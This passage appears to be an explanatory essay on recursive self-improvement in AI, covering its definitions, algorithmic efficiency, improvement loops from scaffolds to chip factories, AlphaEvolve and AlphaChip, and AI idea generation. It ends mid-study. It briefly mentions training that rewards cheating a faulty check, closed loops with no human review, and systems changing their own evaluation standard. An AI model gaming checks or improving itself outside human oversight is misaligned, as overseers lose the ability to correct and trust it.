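# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the capabilities it needs, whether its gains compound, and whether it would break our models of the future

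## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at helping to build the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards and plausibly coined it.

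*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a system whose changes to itself would increase its ability to make further changes. Self-improvement is recursive only if it has this effect. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets better at chess but not at improving chess programs. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, pointed out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that this weaker kind of self-improvement has existed for decades.

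### How an AI system is made

Most of the current debate is about large language models and the software around them. At the core of each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors slightly. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about language and the world and is good at continuing documents, but it is unreliable at carrying out tasks.

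Post-training makes the model useful. Some of this work relies on example answers and ratings from people, and a growing part relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models that learn this way from problems with checkable answers pick up habits such as backtracking and checking their own work. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* notes that the same habits appear when the model writes stories, though nobody trained it this way on stories. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the turn to reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

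A model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold (some researchers say "harness"), the code that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a procedure to follow. A model running in a loop with a scaffold is an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, point out that both people and the agent running inside a scaffold can inspect and edit it. A model's weights, however, are billions of numbers that nobody can read through and correct, so the usual way to change them is more training.

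All of this runs on chips, specialised processors that perform vast numbers of multiplications in parallel, with thousands of them wired together in a data centre. Compute is the amount of calculation they do, and a laboratory spends it in three ways:

- Training compute makes the model that the laboratory will actually use or sell.
- Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly in trial runs whose weights never reach a product.
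- Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or for the laboratory's own researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the analyst Josh You that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs and 90% on experiments. This matters for RSI because a laboratory that replaced its whole research staff with AI tomorrow would need inference compute to run the new researchers and experimental compute to test their ideas, and both would have to come from the same stock of chips.

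### Algorithmic efficiency

Models improve because developers use more compute and find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how good the methods are. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

Suppose a laboratory needs 90 days to train a model to a certain level on a fixed set of chips. If A triples in a year, reaching that level takes a third of the training compute, so the same chips need 30 days. After another tripling, they need 10. The laboratory could instead keep the run at 90 days after the first tripling and get a model as good as the old methods would have produced in 270 days. If it also quadruples its training compute, the two gains multiply, and the model is as good as one trained by the old methods with twelve times the compute. The product of A and training compute is called effective compute.

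Some of the better methods are new designs. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer in 2017–2018 made a huge difference, and the advantage grows with scale. Other methods correct how models are trained. In 2022, developers learned that they had been dividing their compute badly between model size and the amount of training text.

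Tripling each year is a realistic but uncertain figure. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts post-training, follows only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Much of that gap probably arises because the two studies measure different things. Treating A as a single number is also a problem. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Hans Gundlach and others that puts pretraining gains at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some improvements deliver their full benefit only to a laboratory with a great deal of compute.

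### Three definitions, and cases that separate them

Everyone who uses the term RSI means that what AI can do feeds back into how AI is made, but they disagree about how much feedback counts. Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorted the competing usages and decided to stop using the term in any technical sense.

Under the loosest definition, any feedback from AI into its own development counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR lists Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term this way. By this definition RSI is not new, since developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun observed in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. But the definition is too broad, because almost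 every technology helps to improve itself at some point. People use computers to design computers, for example. Researchers still apply the label freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that had built and tested some kind of self-improving loop, and in 90 of them the researchers called their own loop or system RSI.

A much stricter definition requires full automation of AI research, with AI doing every step of making its successor and no human labour needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no such system exists yet. Weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to early signs that AI was contributing to faster AI research at Anthropic, which would not count as RSI under the stricter definition.

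Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed. The test is whether the percentage growth rate of A rises as A rises. Suppose A is 100 and a year's research adds 30, so A grows by 30%. Later, A reaches 200. If research now adds 60 a year, growth is still 30% and progress is only exponential. If it adds 70, growth has risen to 35% and progress is accelerating. If it adds 50, growth has fallen to 25% and the process is fizzling out.

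Economists put the same condition in terms of an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Acceleration requires that a one percent rise in A, counting every route by which better AI feeds back into research, raises the yearly addition to A by more than one percent. (The researcher Nathan Lambert builds a related requirement into the term RSI itself and keeps it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising.)

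Anthropic in late 2026 is a clear case of feedback without full automation. Its model, Claude, writes most of the company's code, and METR judged that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR also concluded that AI could not make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The doubling doesn't establish self-sustaining acceleration, because leading laboratories have also been adding staff and chips, which the definition holds constant.

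Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Imagine a laboratory with no human researchers and a fixed set of chips. In the first year, its AI raises A from 100 to 200 and builds a better successor. Each model goes on to build the next, but the easy ideas are gone, so A reaches only 300 in the second year and 390 in the third. Annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 30%. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with those who treat full automation as sufficient for an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may limit progress.

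Progress could also accelerate while people remain involved. Suppose a fixed group of 500 researchers chooses the problems and judges the results while AI does everything else. If each new model lets them direct enough extra work to more than offset the growing difficulty, progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this possibility in its mathematical model. A loop can pass most of its gains on to the next round while humans keep a substantial role, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. Anthropic thinks its own evidence points to a future roughly like this, with compounding gains under human direction.

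Amdahl's law limits how much such a loop can speed up. If the human part takes 5% of the original time and cannot go any faster, the whole process can become at most 20 times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. The acceleration would eventually stall unless AI took over the human part too, though a twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous.

Given these cases, RSI is best used as a broad term for any process in which AI contributes to better AI, which then contributes more. Used this way, the term conveys little without a description of what humans are doing, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly insists on specifying both how much they are involved and where. Even "fully automated" needs a careful definition, because AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies keep employing people out of habit or because regulators require it. "Intelligence explosion"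 also has different meanings. Most writers use it for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

### What improves, and who checks it

The word "self" is also confusing because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly it refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and the "self" may well be a whole laboratory of people, agents, tests and machines. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates "hard" RSI, where an AI modifies itself, from "easy" RSI, where it builds a successor, and suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.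 An agent that edits its own scaffold falls somewhere between the two.

Chen and colleagues offer a finer map. They sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, the first of which is what the system improves. In the largest group, with 393 papers, a system improves its behaviour while in use, by revising a draft, adjusting its weights to the task at hand or rewriting its scaffold. In another 340 it generates data or rewards and trains on them, so that the gain stays in the weights. A further 318 concern the evaluator, the test or judge that decides what counts as "better". Only 139 deal with AI that does AI research, where an improvement can spread from one system to others. (The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.)

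The second axis is how far humans remain in the loop. For example, an agent might propose faster training code. If an engineer reviews each change, there is a human in the loop. If a test suite accepts or rejects the changes and the engineer audits the outcome before anything goes into use, the human is on the loop. If the agent applies whatever passes the tests and no person reviews it, the loop is closed. Nearly all the papers in the survey belong to the middle case, though the survey's search terms shaped the sample. Frontier laboratories publish only part of what they do, so their internal practice could be different.

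Chen and colleagues make another distinction that applies across this grid. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside standard, while "open-ended" RSI also lets the system change the standard. Open-ended RSI is more demanding than full automation, because a laboratory with no human researchers would still count as bounded if its AI worked towards tests that people had written and that it could not alter.

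Chen and colleagues name two limits of the grid. It takes the objective as given, so it doesn't show whether a system is still pursuing the right thing. And if one system improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, the grid puts these changes in three separate boxes without showing that they were stages in a single development. A system's position on the grid also doesn't show how large the gains are, or whether one round makes the next any easier.

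### The two questions

How much recursive self-improvement matters depends on whether its gains would compound, with each round making the next one faster or larger, or whether harder problems and scarce chips would offset them. If the gains did compound, it is unclear whether existing models of the future would fail, as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued when he wrote about a "singularity."

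Experts have not settled even the first of these. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether more automation would make AI progress accelerate or plateau. More data may not resolve the dispute, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works and can fit the same observations to them. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

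## How an AI system could improve its software and hardware

AI can help improve AI in at least seven areas, from the code around a model (its scaffold) to the buildings that house its chips. In each area, the AI proposes a change, the change is kept if it passes a test, and each change that is kept helps the AI find the next one. The time this loop takes, called the generation time, ranges from minutes for a scaffold to years for a factory.

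| Loop | What the AI changes | Test | Generation time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Instructions, tools, memory, search procedure | Scores on a set of tasks | Minutes to days | The weights stay the same |
| Cheaper inference | Kernels, caching, job scheduling | Same answers in less time on real chips | Days | The chip's peak speed; the component's share of total cost |
| Post-training | Practice tasks, automatic checks, weights | Unseen tasks, including other kinds of task | Days to weeks | Work that no machine can check |
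| Pretraining | Network design, training text, learning procedure | Small trial runs, then a full-size one | Months | Compute, data, predictions from small runs |
| Chip design | Architecture, circuits, layout | Simulation and formal checks, then finished chips | One to three years, plus manufacture | Verification, manufacture |
| Chip factories | Printing patterns, process settings, machines | Simulation, then trial wafers | Years | Construction, equipment, physical trials |
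| Data centres | Site plans, cooling, power supply | Performance once running | A year or more | Electricity, permits, building work, money |

These generation times are rough. Published figures exist for tuning kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip), for frontier training runs and for chip design. The others are estimates based on the steps involved.

### Rewriting the scaffold

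A scaffold is quick to change because it is ordinary text and code. An agent might reword its instructions, add a tool or change how it searches through ideas, then test the new version on a set of tasks. If the score rises both on those tasks and on others that weren't used to develop the new scaffold, it can go into use the same day.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, gives an idea of how much a scaffold can add. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next round. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) removed parts of this scaffold while the system searched for faster ways to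 multiply matrices. Results were significantly worse when the system could not reuse earlier programs, and also when the models could not improve their own prompts.

A better scaffold still only organises what the model can already do. The returns presumably shrink once the obvious faults are gone.

### Making inference cheaper

Cutting the cost of running a model by 20% would let a laboratory run 25% more AI researchers on the same chips.

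Kernels are a natural target because they are easier to test than most research ideas. The AI runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, checks that the answers match, and times both. AlphaEvolve sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a kernel that most Transformers rely on, by 32%. Novikov and colleagues checked every proposed version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final one was correct for all possible inputs.

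Agents now write whole kernels as well as adjusting existing ones. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that started from slow, general code and built FlashAttention kernels of 3,600 and 10,200 lines for two generations of Nvidia chips, without the usual libraries. The slow code handled anything the fast code didn't yet cover, so the answers stayed correct throughout. In *CAKE* (2026), an agent improved a kernel in FlashInfer, a library for running language models, and cut its running time by 18–23% on average across 35 input sizes. In a harder trial, the agent could time an official kernel but not see its code. Its replacement was 2.05 times as fast on average across six input sizes.

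The smaller gain may be more informative, because six input sizes is a small sample. *Ask, Don't Equip* warns that when developers score a kernel on only a few sizes, the speed-up shrinks in production.

### Ceilings on single components

If a kernel runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed, a perfect rewrite would double its speed. After that, no amount of intelligence could make the same arithmetic run faster on the same chip. If the kernel already runs at 80% of peak, a rewrite could make it at most 25% faster.

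Amdahl's law usually sets a much lower limit for the whole system. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini. This made the kernels involved 23% faster on average but shortened training by only 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts running time by about 19%, so these kernels must have taken up roughly 5% of training time, and even eliminating that time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. The saving in engineers' time was larger. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days instead of several months, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), states that such work previously took weeks.

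Data-centre scheduling has a different kind of limit. When a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time to spare, that processor time is stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for deciding which machine should take each job, using a simulator built from records of Google's past workloads. The formula beat the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search, so Google rolled it out everywhere. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, equivalent to adding many machines without new construction. But stranded resources are finite, so a second search has less left to recover.

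Gains are larger where people have done less optimising. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year. Gemini's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to their own code.

A new method could get past these limits if it needs less arithmetic, because that gain isn't capped by the chip's peak speed. Each new generation of chips also makes room for further gains, because it needs new kernels and existing code doesn't use everything the new chips can do.

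### Post-training on tasks a machine can check

In this loop, the AI makes its own training tasks. For example, it might add a bug to a working program and keep the program's tests, which pass again only once the bug is fixed. A model then learns to fix the bug through reinforcement learning. The task must be hard enough that some attempts fail, but not so hard that they all do, because otherwise the results don't show which approaches work better.

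Unlike a new scaffold, this kind of training changes the model's weights, so the benefit may carry over to other work, though how far is uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI research is well suited to it because agents can quickly test whether a change helps. In biology, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. A faulty check does damage because training rewards whatever passes it, including cheating.

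The other loops could also strengthen this one. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would probably make the next AlphaEvolve better.

### Better pretraining

Improvements to pretraining affect everything a model does, but testing each idea at full size is impractical. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest current training runs take three months or more. Researchers therefore try an idea on a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how the idea will work in a large model.

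Suppose a new network design saves 20% of training compute in a tiny model, 12% in one ten times larger, and 7% in one ten times larger again. A researcher who tested only the tiny model would think the design was excellent, even though it would be close to worthless at the frontier if the trend continued. A major uncertainty is whether small experiments can predict frontier results. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolations from very small models already work and that more research could improve them, but they consider the evidence mixed. Data is another limit, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

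The gains are still large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for seven years, which no single kernel could have delivered. Better efficiency also shortens the loop, and developers can avoid some of the remaining wait by repeatedly post-training one pretrained model, though it's unclear how far that can go.

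### Better chip designs

To design a chip, engineers decide its overall architecture, describe its circuits in a hardware language, translate that description into logic gates, lay the parts out and check the result. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts this at 18 to 36 months for leading-edge chips, with human labour making up 50–70% of the cost. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to automate this work, so it has a reason to stress how slow and expensive chip design is.

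The best-known and most disputed case of AI in chip design is a method, later named AlphaChip, that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, should go. A neural network places the blocks one at a time on a grid. Calculating the full wiring for every attempt would take too long, so training rewards the network based on a quick estimate that combines wire length, density and congestion. The paper reported that the method produced layouts at least comparable to those made by human designers in under six hours.

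In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of AlphaChip's creators, defend it mainly by pointing to its use. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one version of its TPU, the company's own AI chip, then 15 in another and 25 in a third. They also report that in a blind internal comparison on 20 TPU blocks, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

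Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, got worse results from AlphaChip than from simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and becomes steadily less willing to accept bad ones. Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego team had not first trained the network on earlier layouts, had given it too little compute, had stopped training too soon and had used outdated chip technology. The team answered these objections with new tests in a revised version of its paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). It started from Google's pre-trained network, used 256 data-collecting processes instead of 26, doubled the training iterations and added 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip, with far less compute.

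Google's TPU blocks aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison that favours AlphaChip. Patrick Madden, one of the critics, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself if the method works. Google probably wouldn't put bad layouts into chips it depends on, so its use of AlphaChip's layouts is decent evidence that they are good enough. It is much weaker evidence that they beat layouts from a well-tuned older algorithm. The comparison with older algorithms matters for recursive self-improvement because a gain that simulated annealing could have produced didn't require better AI.

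AlphaEvolve's contribution to chip circuits has a similar weakness. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and TPU designers confirmed that the new version worked, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory. The update gives no figures for how much faster or more efficient the resulting chips are.

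Other work in 2026 aims to automate the whole design process. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used a language-model agent on one workstation to take a simple processor from a written description to a finished layout. That processor is much simpler than a modern AI chip, and in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether general-purpose coding agents can complete the process reliably. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that the company Architect Labs claims to have designed a chip almost entirely with AI, but adds that human engineers across the industry still define the architecture.

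Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence (2025), which says it aims to create a loop in which AI designs chips and those chips train better AI. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), designing a chip takes between six months and two years, and they hope to cut this to a week and to optimise the whole chip at once instead of block by block. The company has not yet achieved these aims.

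### Factories and data centres

AI can also improve how factories make chips. Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to get a several-fold speedup in its simulations of lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Google DeepMind says this allows much larger simulations. Faster simulation should reduce the number of physical trials, but a factory still has to process real wafers to learn whether a new setting works, and someone still has to build any better machine that AI designs.

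AI can help to plan sites, cooling and power for data centres. AlphaEvolve helped a neural network to find workable solutions to a standard problem in running electricity grids in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Better planning may get more out of an existing grid, but new capacity still needs cables, substations and people to install them.

### Why software loops close faster

A cycle of software improvement can finish within days because the finished improvement is a file. Once a faster kernel passes its tests, a laboratory can copy it to every compatible chip it owns and, the same day, use the freed compute to run more agents that look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware, where gains typically require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

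Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months, and manufacturing, testing and installing it takes another 12. If AI cut the design time to one week, the loop would shrink from 36 months to a little over 12, making it about three times as fast. Further progress in design would then save almost no time, so AI would have to speed up the physical work to shorten the loop much more. The new chips would also make up only a small part of the laboratory's stock at first, because factories can produce only a limited number each month.

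### The abilities required

Consider a project to find a better mix of text for pretraining. To do it alone, an AI would have to:

1. choose the problem, on the guess that the text is a better use of scarce compute than, say, the network's design;
2. propose an idea, such as saving the hardest mathematics for the end of training;
3. write the code that sorts the text and changes the order;
4. run the experiments and debug them, since a disappointing result could come from a bad idea or a broken program;
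5. judge the results, telling a real gain from a lucky run;
6. predict whether a gain in small models will hold in one a thousand times larger;
7. manage the project over months, remembering what failed and dropping work that isn't paying off.

Most loops can do without at least one of these abilities if a person or a fixed program fills the gap. AlphaEvolve, for example, made its gains without choosing its own problems. The scaffold, inference, post-training and chip-layout loops can all run this way as long as people keep supplying targets. But a system that has brought a kernel close to peak speed has little left to gain there, and if it can't choose a new problem, it has to wait for a person to supply one. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

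Good ideas matter less when each test takes little compute. Simulated annealing lays out chips well by trying an enormous number of random changes. This would be hopeless in pretraining, where a serious test can occupy thousands of chips. An AI that couldn't write code could still place blocks on a chip, or practise on checkable tasks using training software that people had written, but it couldn't rewrite kernels or most of a scaffold.

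When an AI improves kernels, a fixed evaluator runs the experiments and judges the results, so the AI doesn't need to be able to do either. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs such an evaluator. Pretraining research requires much more judgement, and AI is still weak at debugging. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

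Pretraining depends on the ability to predict results at larger scale. Chip design requires something similar, because engineers must commit to a design based on simulations. Developers do not need this ability for scaffolds, and barely need it for kernels, because they can test both under the conditions in which they will use them. Some results on prediction are encouraging. For example, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

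The ability to manage long projects matters least in the fast loops, which consist of many short tasks with a score after each. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. That ability is enough for work on a kernel, but a chip project requires keeping thousands of decisions consistent for a year or more, and a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the project by months.

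## Combining knowledge across fields

A language model has an advantage over any human researcher in proposing ideas, because its training text covers almost every field. If the solution to a problem in one field has already been published in another, specialists in both can miss it for decades. A model trained on both literatures might connect them.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones explained why specialists tend to become narrower. Researchers must learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. As this knowledge grows, they can study for longer, or learn a smaller part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found signs of both in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about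 eight months per decade. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely each decade to change technical field between consecutive patents.

The burden is much lighter for AI. Jones's argument depends on the fact that people can't transfer their knowledge directly, so every new researcher starts from nothing. A laboratory trains a model once and copies its weights, and every copy contains some knowledge of chemistry as well as computer science.

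### Undiscovered public knowledge

In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that missed connections of this kind exist. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* defines as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields don't know of each other. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, someone who reads both can infer a link between A and C that nobody has written down.

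The best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet* reconstructs the search:

1. Swanson looked through the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff.
2. Swanson then searched the research on these properties of blood for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's.
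3. Some of those articles reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. Put together, the two sets of articles implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no one had proposed.

Swanson published the medical argument in 1986, and researchers at Albany Medical College tested it. In their trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and researchers timed how long their fingers withstood cold. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients who had attacks at the start and no underlying disease, cold did not set off an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 on fish oil and one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

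In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took this as support for the method. The groups were small, so the medical evidence was modest, but a hypothesis assembled from published articles had held up for at least some patients when tested.

Programs that later searched for such connections automatically found fish oil among many other candidates. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked everything that shared intermediate topics with Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. Another program, in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used only articles from before 1986 and started with 1,852 concepts that might link Raynaud's to other topics. Heavy filtering cut these to 47 and moved fish oil from 128th to 45th place. A researcher who tested the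 candidates in that improved ranking in order, one 17-week trial at a time, would still need more than 14 years to reach fish oil.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth* in which new ideas come from combining old ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this and later models, illustrates it with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield 61 more ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for a few periods and then explodes, with 1.6 million pairs to test by period five and 153 million by period six.

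The explosion ends when nobody can pay for all the tests. If each test cost $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for 21 million, more than enough for period five but far too few for period six. After that, extra ideas make no difference, and growth depends on how fast the resources for testing grow. Weitzman concluded that because possible ideas are abundant, the capacity to turn them into usable ones ultimately limits growth.

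A machine that produces ideas quickly reaches this limit almost immediately. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and one idea in 50 works, so it gets two improvements a month. If an AI writes a million more ideas of the same quality, the laboratory still runs 100 experiments and gets two improvements. But if the AI can pick ideas well enough that one in ten works, the laboratory gets ten. Researchers often call this ability "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues cite a lack of it as one reason AI research might continue to depend on people.

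Tests that need less labor and computing would help too. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that turned more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models into working experiments on pretraining. This saves programmers' time, but every experiment still uses chips. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of real runs by training models on predicted experimental results, though the method can presumably be only as good as the predictions.

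Even a very fast machine couldn't test every combination of ideas. If a combination can include any number of ideas, 266 ideas allow about 10<sup>80</sup> combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to the essay, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl therefore doubt that AI could keep up with the growing number of combinations forever. But they think AI could help by pointing researchers to useful knowledge from elsewhere, which is closer to what Swanson did.

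### From number theory to geometry

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had made such a connection in mathematics. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives *n*<sup>1 + C/log log *n*</sup>, where C is a constant. The term C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

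The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The conjecture had ruled out any such δ. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. He described the gain as roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone*.

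The new arrangements come from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system called number fields. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Adding a number of size 1 to a point moves it by one unit, so a number system with many such numbers produces many unit distances. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number fields. Each behaves like a grid in many dimensions, and the proof projects a bounded piece of this grid onto the plane in a way that keeps the unit steps intact. As the number of dimensions rises, the number of points and the number of unit distances per point both grow exponentially. The number of unit distances per point therefore grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of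 points, and δ is the exponent of that power.

This works only if the fields do not become too irregular as they grow. Number theorists had known for decades how to build infinite "towers" of fields with that property, but no one had applied them to this problem. In that respect the case resembles fish oil. But Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, also list earlier uses of such towers in coding theory and sphere packing, so the tools had already been used outside number theory. They add that the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was not altogether new, and that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. The model wrote in its reasoning, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Its advantage may have been its willingness to pursue an approach that experts expected to fail, as much as its breadth.

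People did substantial work before and after the model produced the proof. OpenAI's staff chose the Erdős problems on which they tested it. The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Alon and colleagues wrote a shorter and more general version, using Sawin's simplification of one step, and explained how the result relates to earlier work.

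Mathematics suits this kind of discovery because a proof can be tested without patients or a data centre. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that an AI can carry ideas between fields, but it describes only one success from the collection, so it is a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed.

### AI ideas before and after testing

Reasoning alone can't show whether most research ideas will work, and two Stanford studies show how misleading an untested idea can be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

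In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Of these, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent about 103 hours each on average and wrote up their results in short papers. Fifty-eight reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects out of ten.

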